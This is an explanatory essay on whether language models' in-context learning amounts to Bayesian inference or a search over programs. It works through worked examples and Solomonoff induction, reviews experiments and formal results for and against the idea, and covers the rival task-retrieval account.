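# Is In-Context Learning a Search Over Programs?

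## What it means to call in-context learning a search over programs

In-context learning is a language model's use of examples in its prompt to do a task, with no change to its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns text into predictions). *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that reads "hello->bonjour", "thank you->merci", "goodbye->". A capable model continues with "au revoir", although the prompt contains no instruction to translate. Each completed pair of input and output is called a demonstration. The query is "goodbye", the new input whose output the model must predict.

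The model does this by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it gives high probability to the token that comes next at each point in a very large body of text. A forward pass is one run of the network, from the prompt to a probability for every possible next token. It goes through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. To produce a longer answer, the model adds its latest token to the prompt and runs again.

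Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) first showed that in-context learning works across a wide range of tasks, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They used OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and 96 layers. They called a prompt few-shot when it held several demonstrations (typically 10 to 100), one-shot when it held one, and zero-shot when it held only an instruction. The most telling tests were artificial puzzles. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word after a random punctuation mark or space was inserted between its letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It solved about 8% of these with no demonstration, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. On words with their letters rotated ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably"), its accuracy rose from about 4% to 22% to 38%. Demonstrations did not help with words spelled backwards, where accuracy stayed below 1%.

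The weights were the same in all three conditions, so the improvement came from something the network computed while reading the prompt. Brown and colleagues did not claim to know what that computation was. They thought GPT-3 probably learned the word puzzles from the prompt and had clearly learned translation in training, and they left open where other tasks fall between these two cases.

One proposal is that the model infers a program from the examples in its prompt. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) describes in-context learning as "under-specified program induction". *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that discover how unfamiliar environments work, says that program induction "searches for executable explanations of examples". In-context learning is under-specified in this sense because a handful of examples usually fit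 more than one explanation.

### Three rules and two demonstrations

Suppose a prompt contains one demonstration, 2→4, and the query 5. A hypothesis is a candidate rule that maps every possible input to an output, or to a distribution over outputs. The hypothesis space is the set of all rules that a learner can consider. In this example it has three members: "double", "add two" and "square". Each rule is a program when it is written out as steps in some language, so it has a length, and a computer can run it on inputs that no demonstration covers.

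Before it sees any demonstration the learner gives each hypothesis a weight, its prior. Let these be 0.5 for "double", 0.3 for "add two" and 0.2 for "square". The weight after the demonstrations is the posterior, and Bayes' rule gives it:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis, $D$ is the set of demonstrations, and $P(D \mid h)$ is the probability that the rule would have produced those labels. For a deterministic rule, this probability is 1 if the rule fits every demonstration and 0 otherwise.

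All three rules turn 2 into 4. Each therefore keeps its prior weight, and the learner is none the wiser about which of them holds. It can still predict. The posterior predictive is the prediction that comes from averaging the hypotheses' predictions, each weighted by its posterior:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h \mid D)$$

For the query 5, this puts probability 0.5 on the answer 10, 0.3 on 7 and 0.2 on 25. This is called model averaging, where "model" means a hypothesis, not the language model. It averages probabilities rather than answers. The weighted mean of the answers is 12.1, which none of the rules outputs for 5. Model selection instead predicts with only the hypothesis that has the highest posterior, so it gives 10 probability 1.

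The next demonstration is 3→9. "Double" would have given 6 and "add two" would have given 5, so the probability of each drops to zero. Only "square" remains, so the denominator in Bayes' rule is now its weight, 0.2, and its probability rises to 0.2/0.2 = 1.

| Rule | Prior | Posterior after 2→4 | Answer for 5 | Posterior after 3→9 as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| double | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| add two | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7 | 0 |
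| square | 0.2 | 0.2 | 25 | 1 |

Averaging and selection both end with a probability of 1 for 25, but the probability climbs gradually from 0.2 under averaging and jumps from 0 under selection. The top answer is 10 and then 25 in both cases, which is why much of the evidence on this question relies on the model's probabilities.

The example is simple because its space contains only three rules. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that, in general, many functions agree on every pair in a finite prompt but disagree on the query. "Square, except that 5 gives 11" fits both demonstrations, so only the prior rules it out.

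### Why short programs might get more weight

One long-standing way to set a prior is by length. There is no longest program, and the weights have to sum to one, so on the whole they must shrink as programs grow. A common scheme gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, which makes a rule that needs ten extra bits start out 1,024 times less likely. (Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that no computer can fully carry out, weighs every possible program by its length and its fit to the data.)

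Such a prior penalises memorising. The program "if the input is 2, output 4; if it is 3, output 9; otherwise output 0" fits the demonstrations as well as "square" does, but it needs another clause for every new pair, while "square" stays the same length. Bigelow and colleagues make a similar point with coin flips, where one head followed by seven tails has a shorter description than an irregular run of the same length. If the learner also selects one program instead of averaging over several, its task is to find the shortest program consistent with the data.

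Length depends on the language, though. In a language with a built-in squaring instruction, "square" may be the shortest rule of the three. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, encountered this dependence in a machine called F, which has five instructions and a tape that starts with zeros. Short programs print zeros easily on such a tape, so the raw length prior gave only a 0.278 chance that an output would begin with 1. They had to make the machine symmetrical to remove the bias. A language model's prior, if it has one, comes from its training text and may not track length in any language a programmer would recognise.

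### Three claims that share a name

The statement that in-context learning is a search over programs can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is behavioural, that the model predicts as if it weighed hypotheses. Given 2→4 and then asked about 5, it would spread its probability over 10 (double), 7 (add 2) and 25 (square) in proportion to some prior, and given 3→9 as well it would move to 25. A stronger, representational claim is that some internal state stands for "square" and the answer depends on that state. The strongest claim is procedural, that the model reaches "square" by search, generating candidate rules, testing them against the demonstrations and keeping or rejecting each one.

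Some systems do search in this sense. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2022) describes AlphaCode, which writes programs for competition problems. In its most aggressive setting, it draws a million candidate programs from a neural network, whose learned distribution guides the search, and discards those that fail the tests.

A language model could match the posterior predictive without searching over programs. Suppose its training text contains many number sequences, half of them made by doubling, three tenths by adding two and a fifth by squaring. After 2→4 and the query 5, the next token is 10 half the time, 7 three tenths of the time and 25 a fifth of the time. Training for next-token prediction rewards exactly those probabilities, and the network may learn to compute them directly. This is called amortised inference, because the work is done during training and the trained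 network can then directly compute an answer that would otherwise need a search or a sum over hypotheses.

Search also doesn't guarantee good Bayesian behaviour. A model that tried rules in random order and stopped at the first one that fit would generate and test candidates without using the prior. So each claim is more specific than the last about what happens inside the model, but a claim doesn't always imply the one before it.

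One surprising answer doesn't refute the behavioural claim, because the claim doesn't specify a prior. For example, a model that sees 2→4 and answers 7 for 5 may simply favour "add two". Testing the claim requires fixing the prior in advance or finding a pattern of answers that no reasonable prior allows. Ozelim and Zenil did some of both. They enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on their machine F, weighted them by length and computed the exact posterior predictive for each prompt. The language models they tested answered up to 92% of queries correctly. Yet of the 46 model configurations that exposed their probabilities, 45 were further from the exact posterior predictive than a baseline that picks each symbol at random. A model can therefore answer correctly even when its probabilities are far from this particular ideal. The prompts did not describe F or its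 prior, so part of the gap may reflect a different prior rather than bad updating.

Their other test needs no agreement on the prior. It scores a learner by its surprise, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that turned up. If a Bayesian learner over deterministic rules gives the true rule prior weight $w$, its total surprise never exceeds $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, however long the sequence. In the three-rule example with "square" as the truth, the learner's surprise is zero for 2→4, $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits for 3→9, and zero for every later label. Ozelim and Zenil scored 23,998 sequences of predictions, and the total surprise exceeded 10 bits in 86.7% of them. A defender of the behavioural claim can still say that the models gave the true program a prior below one in a thousand. That is possible, but it is a concession, and longer sequences could require an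 even lower prior.

The representational claim would be weakened if researchers could find no internal state that tracks the rule, or if they found one and changing it didn't affect the model's answers. In the running example, they could record the activity thought to represent the rule on a prompt with 2→4 and 3→6, where only "double" fits, and insert it while the model reads the prompt with 3→9. If that activity does represent the rule, the answer for 5 should change from 25 to 10.

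Finding the state in a network is easier than showing that the network uses it. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend one of three flights over five rounds and learn after each round which flight the user preferred. They compared two versions of the same model. One was trained further on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and matched that assistant's pick 84% of the time. The other was trained further on the users' true choices and matched it 69% of the time. In both, a simple readout from the middle layers could recover approximate probabilities for the user's tastes, but the accuracy of those probabilities did not predict how closely a model's choices followed the ideal policy. Transplanting the probabilities from the better model into the worse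 one closed only part of the gap between them. A network can therefore contain information that researchers can recover but that the network itself makes little use of. Both models had special training for the task, so the experiment is more useful as a template for testing the claim than as evidence about ordinary prompting.

A direct route from demonstrations to answer, with no candidates along the way, would be strong evidence against the procedural claim. If the model were searching, "double" should be active at some point and then disappear once 3→9 rules it out, and prompts that require rejecting more candidates should need more computation. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, found results that look more like the direct route. They gave five small models lists of four words from a common category, such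 as birds or sports, and measured how the list changed the model's internal representation of the last word. They predicted that change by averaging the four words' context-free representations and applying the same linear transformation for every category. Across most layers, this reached more than 80% of the best accuracy possible on new lists for a method that ignores word order, and a more flexible nonlinear network did no better.

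Lepori and colleagues conclude that the process is "*not* implemented as an explicit search over discrete hypotheses", though they consider it compatible with Bayesian inference as a description of what the model computes. This seems right for familiar categories, or at least search seems unnecessary there. The conclusion is much less secure for "square", because their lists contain no input-output pairs, the concepts are commonplace, and they leave open whether the account covers more complex or improvised concepts. A good linear fit also describes only the overall map from words to representation, not the steps the network takes.

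### Who is doing the searching

In the cases so far, the model produces the label immediately. Brown and colleagues meant this case when they located in-context learning "within the forward-pass". A model can also write out its reasoning first. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes one way to elicit this, chain-of-thought prompting, in which the demonstrations include intermediate steps as well as answers. A model that writes "doubling 3 gives 6, not 9, so try squaring" has generated a candidate, tested it and rejected it, and every later forward pass can read the result. The procedural claim may therefore be true of the written text but false of each pass that produced it, since a single pass has only its fixed layers to work with. Evidence about models that answer immediately therefore doesn't establish whether models that write out their reasoning are searching, or vice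 versa.

The person writing the prompt can also do the searching. The AI researcher François Chollet (2023), in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, likens a language model to a database of millions of "vector programs", functions that the network stores as a by-product of learning to predict text. Part of a prompt acts as a key that points to one of these programs. "Rewrite" and "lyrically rephrase" point to slightly different places in program space. In this picture, a user who tries different wordings to find what works best is searching that space, while the model only retrieves the program each wording points to.

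Chollet's picture is close to task retrieval, the first rival of the program account. In task retrieval, the demonstrations help the model recognise a task it learned in training but teach it nothing new. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, a review of the early research, describes several papers that lean towards this view. In the regression account, which *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises, the network fits a function to the demonstrations through internal steps like those of gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections also used to train it. In the similarity account, the model compares the query with the demonstrations and blends or copies the labels of the closest ones, without forming a rule.

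## The case that prompted models infer programs

The best argument for the program account starts from training. Training text comes from a huge number of sources, and most of it isn't labeled with its source. A network that predicts this text as well as possible must therefore infer the source from the words so far, and the best way to do that is by Bayes' rule. Demonstrations in a prompt are further evidence about the source, so if some of the sources are programs, a model that reads demonstrations infers programs.

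The first half of this argument is a short piece of mathematics. Most of the disagreement is about the second half.

### What next-token training rewards

Suppose each training sequence is generated in two stages. A hidden source $\nu$ is chosen with probability $w_\nu$, and that source then generates the symbols $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The network receives only the symbols. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that appears. The product of these probabilities is $\rho(x)$, the probability that the predictor $\rho$ assigns to the whole sequence, so the total loss is $-\log_2 \rho(x)$. Next-token training minimises this loss, which is called log loss.

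Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, set out the rest compactly. Because the source is hidden, the average loss depends only on how often each sequence turns up overall:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

That average splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \xi}\left[-\log_2 \rho(x)\right] = H(\xi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \rho)$$

The entropy $H(\xi)$ is the unpredictability of the data, which no predictor can change. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $\rho$ equals $\xi$. So the best possible predictor is $\xi$ itself, and its prediction for the next symbol is

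$$\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x_{<t})\,\nu(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{\nu'} w_{\nu'}\,\nu'(x_{<t})} = \sum_\nu P(\nu \mid x_{<t})\,\nu(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ means all the symbols before $x_t$. This is the posterior predictive, with sources in place of rules.

Suppose one coin lands heads 20% of the time and another 80%, and each is equally likely to generate a sequence. Out of 100 sequences, about 50 start with heads, 40 from the heads-heavy coin and 10 from the other. A second head follows in 32 of the 40 and 2 of the 10, so heads follows heads in 34 cases out of 50, or 68%. Bayes' rule gives the same number. After one head, the posterior is 0.8 on the heads-heavy coin and 0.2 on the other, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A network that merely matches the frequencies in its data therefore gives the Bayesian answer. The loss also favours model averaging over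 model selection here. If a predictor committed to the heads-heavy coin after the first head and gave heads 80%, its average loss on the second flip would be about 0.06 bits higher.

The derivation describes the optimum, which a real network only approximates. Li and Teng prove that a network close to the optimum on average can still be far from it on rare sources. The derivation also doesn't determine the hypothesis space. The coin data come from a mixture of two coins, but they also fit a single process that includes the rule "after one head, give heads 68%". Both descriptions assign the same probability to every sequence, so no loss can distinguish them. Claiming that a model infers coins, or programs, therefore requires some further reason to describe the data that way.

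The theory does well in laboratory tests, where the experimenter knows the sources. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on sequences from known families of sources and compared them with the exact Bayesian predictor for each family. In one test, they trained one network on the two coins above and another on coins of every possible bias, then had both predict sequences from the two coins. The first network needed 2.293 fewer bits than the second over 256 flips, close to the 2.290 bits that the exact predictors implied it should save by knowing there were only two coins.

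Their more telling test broke the training assumptions. Each token stood for a pair of symbols that evolved independently of each other. Feder and Urbanke then scrambled the labels, which destroyed the independence. A Bayesian predictor that considers only independent pairs can never recover, however much data it sees. Its loss should level off at about 2.24 bits per token above the loss of a predictor that knows the source. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor was 2.30 bits above and the transformer was 2.31. The transformer therefore failed by almost exactly the amount its training prior implies, which would not be expected of a good general-purpose learner without that prior.

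In harder cases, where the pairing of symbols was hidden and changed from sequence to sequence, two-layer networks did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer networks with four times as much training data came within about 0.002 bits of the optimum. But these sources are simple random processes, and the test sequences resemble the training sequences apart from the deliberate changes, while prompts usually don't resemble a language model's training data.

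### Why an unnatural prompt can still work

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with the example of a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", where the right continuation is "Polish". A biography in the training text might go from name to nationality to occupation, but it would hardly ever go from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The prompt is therefore very improbable as text, and it isn't obvious that inference tuned to ordinary documents should work on it.

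"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" models the training text as a mixture of hidden Markov models. In a hidden Markov model, a process moves at random between unobserved states, and each state emits a token. For a biography, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation". Each document is generated by drawing a concept $\theta$ from a prior and running the process with that concept, which sets the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A prompt contains $n$ demonstrations of $k$ tokens each, generated separately from a single concept $\theta^*$ and joined by a delimiter such as a line break.

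A model that has fitted the training text perfectly then predicts

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\; d\theta$$

The proof shows when $p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$ piles up on the right concept. It compares each rival $\theta$ with $\theta^*$ through the average log-likelihood ratio

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

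Apart from the priors, the weight of the rival $\theta$ relative to the true concept $\theta^*$ is $e^{n\,r_n(\theta)}$. If $r_n(\theta)$ converges to a negative number, that weight shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate, and the model ends up predicting with $\theta^*$ alone.

The odd jumps do little harm because they are improbable under every concept. Suppose the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" has a probability of one in a million under both $\theta^*$ and a rival. The factor then appears in the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Only a difference in how improbable the jump is can mislead the model, and Xie and colleagues assume that no delimiter is much more likely under one concept than under another. Meanwhile the tokens inside each demonstration keep adding evidence for $\theta^*$. The model identifies the concept if, for every rival,

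$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side is the average evidence from the $k$ tokens of one demonstration, and the right side is the most that the breaks between demonstrations can distort it. If a demonstration gives 3 bits of evidence on average and each break can reduce that by at most 2, each demonstration still gives at least one bit against the rival on average, and ten demonstrations cut the rival's relative weight by a factor of at least about 1,000. Longer demonstrations help because the left side grows with $k$ and the right side doesn't. The words of the input count as evidence, as well as the label.

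The theorem depends on several generous assumptions: the model fits the training distribution exactly, the number of demonstrations goes to infinity, and the prompt's concept is one of those in the training mixture. To test how much of the result holds without a perfect fit, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a small artificial training set of about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. Networks trained on it learned from prompts, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of demonstrations. The effect disappeared when the training data had only one concept or random transitions between tokens, so the mixture matters, as the theory requires.

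Two other results from Xie and colleagues fit this case less well. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on held-out training text (1.33), but their accuracy on prompts was 81% and 85%. Models with the same average loss on ordinary text can evidently differ on unusual text, and a model's shortfall from the optimum can be concentrated on prompts. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts. The Stanford AI Lab's account of this work describes the model as "locating" a concept it already has, which fits task retrieval at least as well as it fits the inference of a new program.

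### From concepts to programs

The Stanford AI Lab's account suggests treating a concept as a combination of hidden variables, say one for syntax and one for meaning, and adding general operations such as copying and swapping. A model could then infer a combination that never occurred in training. This would help explain why GPT-3 could learn, almost without error, an artificial task with labels such as "animal" for sports and "sport" for vegetables. The input categories and labels were familiar, but GPT-3 had presumably not seen them paired this way.

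If the model can chain and nest enough such operations, its hypothesis space becomes a programming language. In the limiting case the space contains every program, and the ideal predictor for it is Solomonoff induction. Fix a universal machine $U$, meaning one that can run any program. The Solomonoff prior gives a string $x$ the weight

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over programs $p$ whose output starts with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. To avoid double counting, the sum includes only the part of each program that the machine needs to read before it has printed $x$. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, interprets $M(x)$ as the probability that the machine's output starts with $x$ if its program consists of coin flips. The prediction for the next symbol $a$ is $M(a \mid x) = M(xa)/M(x)$.

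Suppose exactly three programs print a string starting with 0101. The shortest has 5 bits and prints 0 next. Another has 8 bits and prints 1 next. The third has 9 bits and runs forever without printing anything more. Their weights are 16/512, 2/512 and 1/512. Solomonoff induction therefore assigns 16/19 (84%) of the total weight to 0, 2/19 (11%) to 1, and the remaining 5% to the possibility that no symbol follows. This is model averaging over programs, since all three contribute to the prediction.

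Let $\mu$ be any source that a computer could simulate, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program for it. If $\mu$ generates the data, the expected squared errors in $M$'s predicted probabilities, summed over an infinite sequence, never exceed $K(\mu) \ln 2$. For a source with a 100-bit program, this bound is about 69, so the errors must shrink toward zero. However, no algorithm can compute $M$, because some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that never print anything. A computer can only approximate $M$ from below, raising its estimate as it finds more programs that contribute.

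Program length depends on the language, which looks like a serious problem for applying the idea to prompts. A stand-alone program that translates English into French would have to contain a dictionary, so its prior would be tiny, and two demonstrations could never single it out. The best reply seems to come from Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), who in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* give the universal machine access to a store of background information $q$ and count only the length of programs that can consult it. For a language model, $q$ could be the trained weights. "Translate into French" is then a short program, because the weights already contain the knowledge of French it needs.

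They also prove that this version is hard to beat. Let $L$ be a predictor's total surprise on the data $x$. Then for any rival predictor $\mu_p$ with code $p$,

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \;\le\; \mathrm{MI}^q(p : x) + c$$

where $M^q$ is the Solomonoff predictor with access to $q$, $\mathrm{MI}^q(p:x)$ is the information about the data that the rival's code contains and $q$ lacks, and $c$ is a constant that depends only on the machine. In other words, a rival can do much better only if it already contains part of the answer.

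This makes the program account far more plausible for everyday tasks, but harder to distinguish from task retrieval. Once a stored skill counts as a short program, the two accounts differ only when the prompt needs a new combination of skills. The program account also becomes harder to refute. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language.

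### Networks trained on random programs

If random programs generate the training sequences, the mixture $\xi$ in the log-loss derivation is the Solomonoff prior, so the best possible network would carry out Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to approach this in practice. They wrote random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept at most 256 symbols of output. These limits replace the uncomputable $M$ with a version that a computer can sample. They then trained several kinds of network, each in three sizes, to predict the outputs without seeing the programs.

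Larger networks generally did better, and all networks had more trouble with the outputs of longer programs, as one would expect from a length prior. All of them also achieved a lower loss than an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff induction, but this doesn't show that they came close to the ideal. Nobody can compute the ideal loss, so the researchers calculated the bound from the length of the one program that had generated each output, after trimming redundant instructions. Many other programs print the same output, which makes the ideal loss lower than the bound, perhaps far lower.

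A separate experiment tested transformers on sequences generated by random trees, which determine how many earlier symbols affect the next one. The optimal predictor for these sequences can be computed exactly, and the largest transformer matched it. This is good evidence that a transformer can learn to average over a large space of hypotheses in its forward pass, although these trees are much simpler than programs in general.

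Transformers trained on program outputs showed a small gain in accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks they had not been trained on, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But they failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. A learner that had found the right program would have kept running it on the longer sequences. However, the networks used a fixed scheme for marking positions and had not been trained on any position beyond 256, which may explain the failure.

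In Grau-Moya and colleagues' theory, a network is guaranteed to converge to the Solomonoff prior only if it can represent that prior and training can find it. They call these assumptions unrealistic. Ebtekar and colleagues add that training a network on some sequences, even perfectly chosen ones, does not logically constrain what it does with others. If these networks generalise, part of the reason must lie in the architecture or the training method.

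### A model trained on text meets program outputs

Ordinary language models learn from human writing, which is very different from the outputs of random programs. In June 2025, a theoretical computer scientist tested how well models trained on text predict such outputs, in a one-week project. The test used the GPT-2 series, the 2019 predecessors of GPT-3, and 10,000 binary sequences from Grau-Moya and colleagues' generator, written as comma-separated zeros and ones. The baselines were Markov models, which predict each bit from a fixed number of preceding bits and were trained on another 10,000 program outputs. The comparison also included a transformer with some training on program outputs.

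That transformer did best, but not by much. Every GPT-2 model easily beat the Markov baselines, and letting the baselines look further back hardly helped. This is striking for models with no special training on such data. If text-trained models had predicted program outputs badly, it would have been hard to keep comparing them to Solomonoff induction.

Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better, however. If more capacity brought a closer approximation to Solomonoff induction, performance should improve steadily with size. The experimenter suggested that the larger models may have stronger priors about text, which interfere at first, and noted that they seemed to do slightly better on long sequences. He was unsure whether the models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that happens to work on these sequences.

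Something other than program inference could explain the result. Random short programs often print constants or simple loops, which a model that has learned to continue repetitions would predict well. A Markov baseline with a short window would miss any loop longer than the window. The result is also in tension with Ozelim and Zenil's finding that nearly all their models gave probabilities further from the exact answer than random guessing did, though the two don't contradict each other because the tests used different machines, models and scores. Beating a weak baseline on average loss is also much easier than matching a posterior.

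A commenter on the experiment distinguished the patterns a model can represent from the way it searches through them. Solomonoff induction considers every program. A language model might have a space of possible patterns that resembles the space of programs, with simpler patterns taking up exponentially more room, but move through it in a completely different way. Even a learner that guessed at random from this space until something fitted the data would roughly reproduce the preference for short programs. Good predictions on program outputs would therefore show that the model's internal "language" is expressive, but they would be very little evidence of how it searches, or whether it does.

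### Two attempts to make the link formal

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, present a proof that training approximates the Solomonoff prior and that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction. Their construction uses a language model to compress text, so that text more probable under the model takes fewer bits to store. They combine the compressed text with a counter and a random seed to get a program that prints the text $x$ and then continues it. They then sum $2^{-\text{length}}$ over all seeds to get a quantity $\bar{M}(x)$.

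The inequality $\bar{M}(x) \le M(x)$ is solid, because these programs are some of the programs that print $x$. Better training also shortens the compressed text and so raises $\bar{M}(x)$. But $\bar{M}(x)$ can rise without coming close to $M(x)$, and Wan and Mei don't estimate the remaining gap. They also build the model's weights into the universal machine so that the weights don't add to the program's length, so $M$ changes from one model to the next.

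The claim about prediction rests on swapping $M$ for $\bar{M}$ in the formula for the next symbol $a$:

$$\frac{M(xa)}{M(x)} \approx \frac{\bar{M}(xa)}{\bar{M}(x)}$$

The proof does not justify the approximation sign. Suppose the true values of $M$ are 0.25 in the numerator and 0.5 in the denominator, so the next symbol has probability 0.5. Then 0.09 and 0.1 are valid lower bounds, but their ratio is 0.9.

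The remaining algebra shows that the ratio on the right equals the language model's own next-token probability, up to a factor that is the same for every token. This would be equally true of an untrained model that gives every token the same probability, because Wan and Mei built $\bar{M}$ from the model's own probabilities. So the theorem depends on the one step that lacks an argument.

Their explanation of in-context learning has the same problem, since it applies the guarantees for $M$ to the model. In their experiment, choosing demonstrations on which the model had low confidence improved text classification compared with choosing ones on which it had high confidence, particularly for smaller models. This method may be useful, but the result gives little support to an explanation based on Solomonoff induction, because most learners gain more from examples they find hard.

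Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, are more cautious and call their claims hypotheses. They rely mainly on earlier proofs that transformers can emulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, given enough memory and numerical precision. They don't show that training finds such weights, let alone that a trained model holds many programs at once and weighs them by length. Young and Witbrock support this last claim only by analogy. For instance, they suggest averaging the weights of networks that emulate different machines, but note that the machines' memories would interfere with each other because they would occupy the same neurons.

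They also report evidence against their own idea. In earlier experiments, transformers generalised well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory and worse on tasks that need more. They therefore propose weaker versions, in which a transformer is a Solomonoff predictor with limited memory, or a Bayesian mixture of simpler machines such as finite automata, which have a fixed number of states. These versions seem much more believable, and they still count as program accounts in a useful sense, because very simple machines can compute "double" and "square" on small numbers. Chedid similarly cautions that, in related work on Bayesian averaging, guarantees that hold under particular statistical assumptions don't automatically carry over to transformer language models in general.

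### What training builds is a separate question

Young and Witbrock list the claim about trained models in use and the claim about training as separate hypotheses. A long essay from January 2026 proposed that deep learning works because training is a practical form of program synthesis, a view that, according to the essay, many researchers at AI labs already held. On this view, gradient descent finds weights that implement simple algorithms made of reusable parts, and this is why networks generalise instead of memorising. The essay presents this as a hypothesis that still lacks a formal statement.

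Its clearest example is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around as on a clock face. Trained on a fraction of all possible pairs, the network first memorised them and did no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, it became almost perfect on the rest too. When researchers took the network apart, they found that it placed numbers on circles and added their angles with trigonometric identities, an algorithm that no one had programmed in.

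Yet this network doesn't learn in context. Its input is two numbers, with no demonstrations, and it runs the same algorithm every time. So although the example is strong evidence about what training can build, it doesn't show what a model infers from a prompt.

The same goes for formal results about training. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that, as tasks grow more complex, the network that best balances fitting its training data against keeping its weights small compresses those data about as well as the best program could. The result assumes that training reaches this global optimum and that the penalty on large weights is carefully calibrated. Even if real training came close, the program would be the whole network, which stays fixed while it reads a prompt.

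Either claim could be true without the other. Training might build a neat algorithm that finds the demonstration most similar to the query and copies its label. The thesis about training would then hold, even though the model inferred no program from its prompt. Or training might produce a disorganised collection of memorised fragments that still makes predictions across many prompts as though it were weighing short programs.

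## The case that prompts retrieve tasks already learned

If training has already stored a large collection of skills in a network, the demonstrations in a prompt may only indicate which skill to use. The pair "hello->bonjour" would then only make translation more likely than the other things that might follow a greeting, without teaching the model any French or requiring it to work out a rule. This is task retrieval, and the best-known evidence for it comes from experiments in which models still did well when researchers put wrong labels in the prompt.

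### A database of programs

Chollet's version of the idea starts from word2vec, a 2013 system from Google that represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, so that words that occur together end up close together. Its developers noticed that adding one fixed vector to almost any male noun gave a point near the female equivalent. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen", though nobody had trained the system to do this. Chollet thinks language models acquire their vector programs in much the same way, but their many layers allow functions far more complex than adding a vector. These programs aren't written as steps in a language, so they have no obvious length, and a prior that favours short programs doesn't directly apply to them.

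A prompt contains both a key that points to a program and the program's input. In Chollet's example, "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the key is the request to rewrite in a style, and the inputs are "Shakespeare" and the poem. A prompt that uses demonstrations instead of an instruction divides the same way, with the demonstrations as the key and the query as the input.

Chollet argues that the model only looks programs up, while users have to search for the best wording. His evidence is that the choice between "rewrite" and "rephrase" matters, even though both words convey the same information about the task. In his view, it wouldn't matter if the model understood the request.

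The database is also continuous, so a lookup can land between stored programs. Halfway between "double" and "add two" is 1.5x + 1, which also turns 2 into 4 and gives 8.5 for the query 5. Model averaging would never produce 8.5, because neither rule gives that answer. Chollet says some of these in-between functions generalise well and others produce nonsense. The account is hard to test because it doesn't specify how far from the stored programs a lookup can land. Chollet offers it as a mental model, and it probably shouldn't be treated as more than that.

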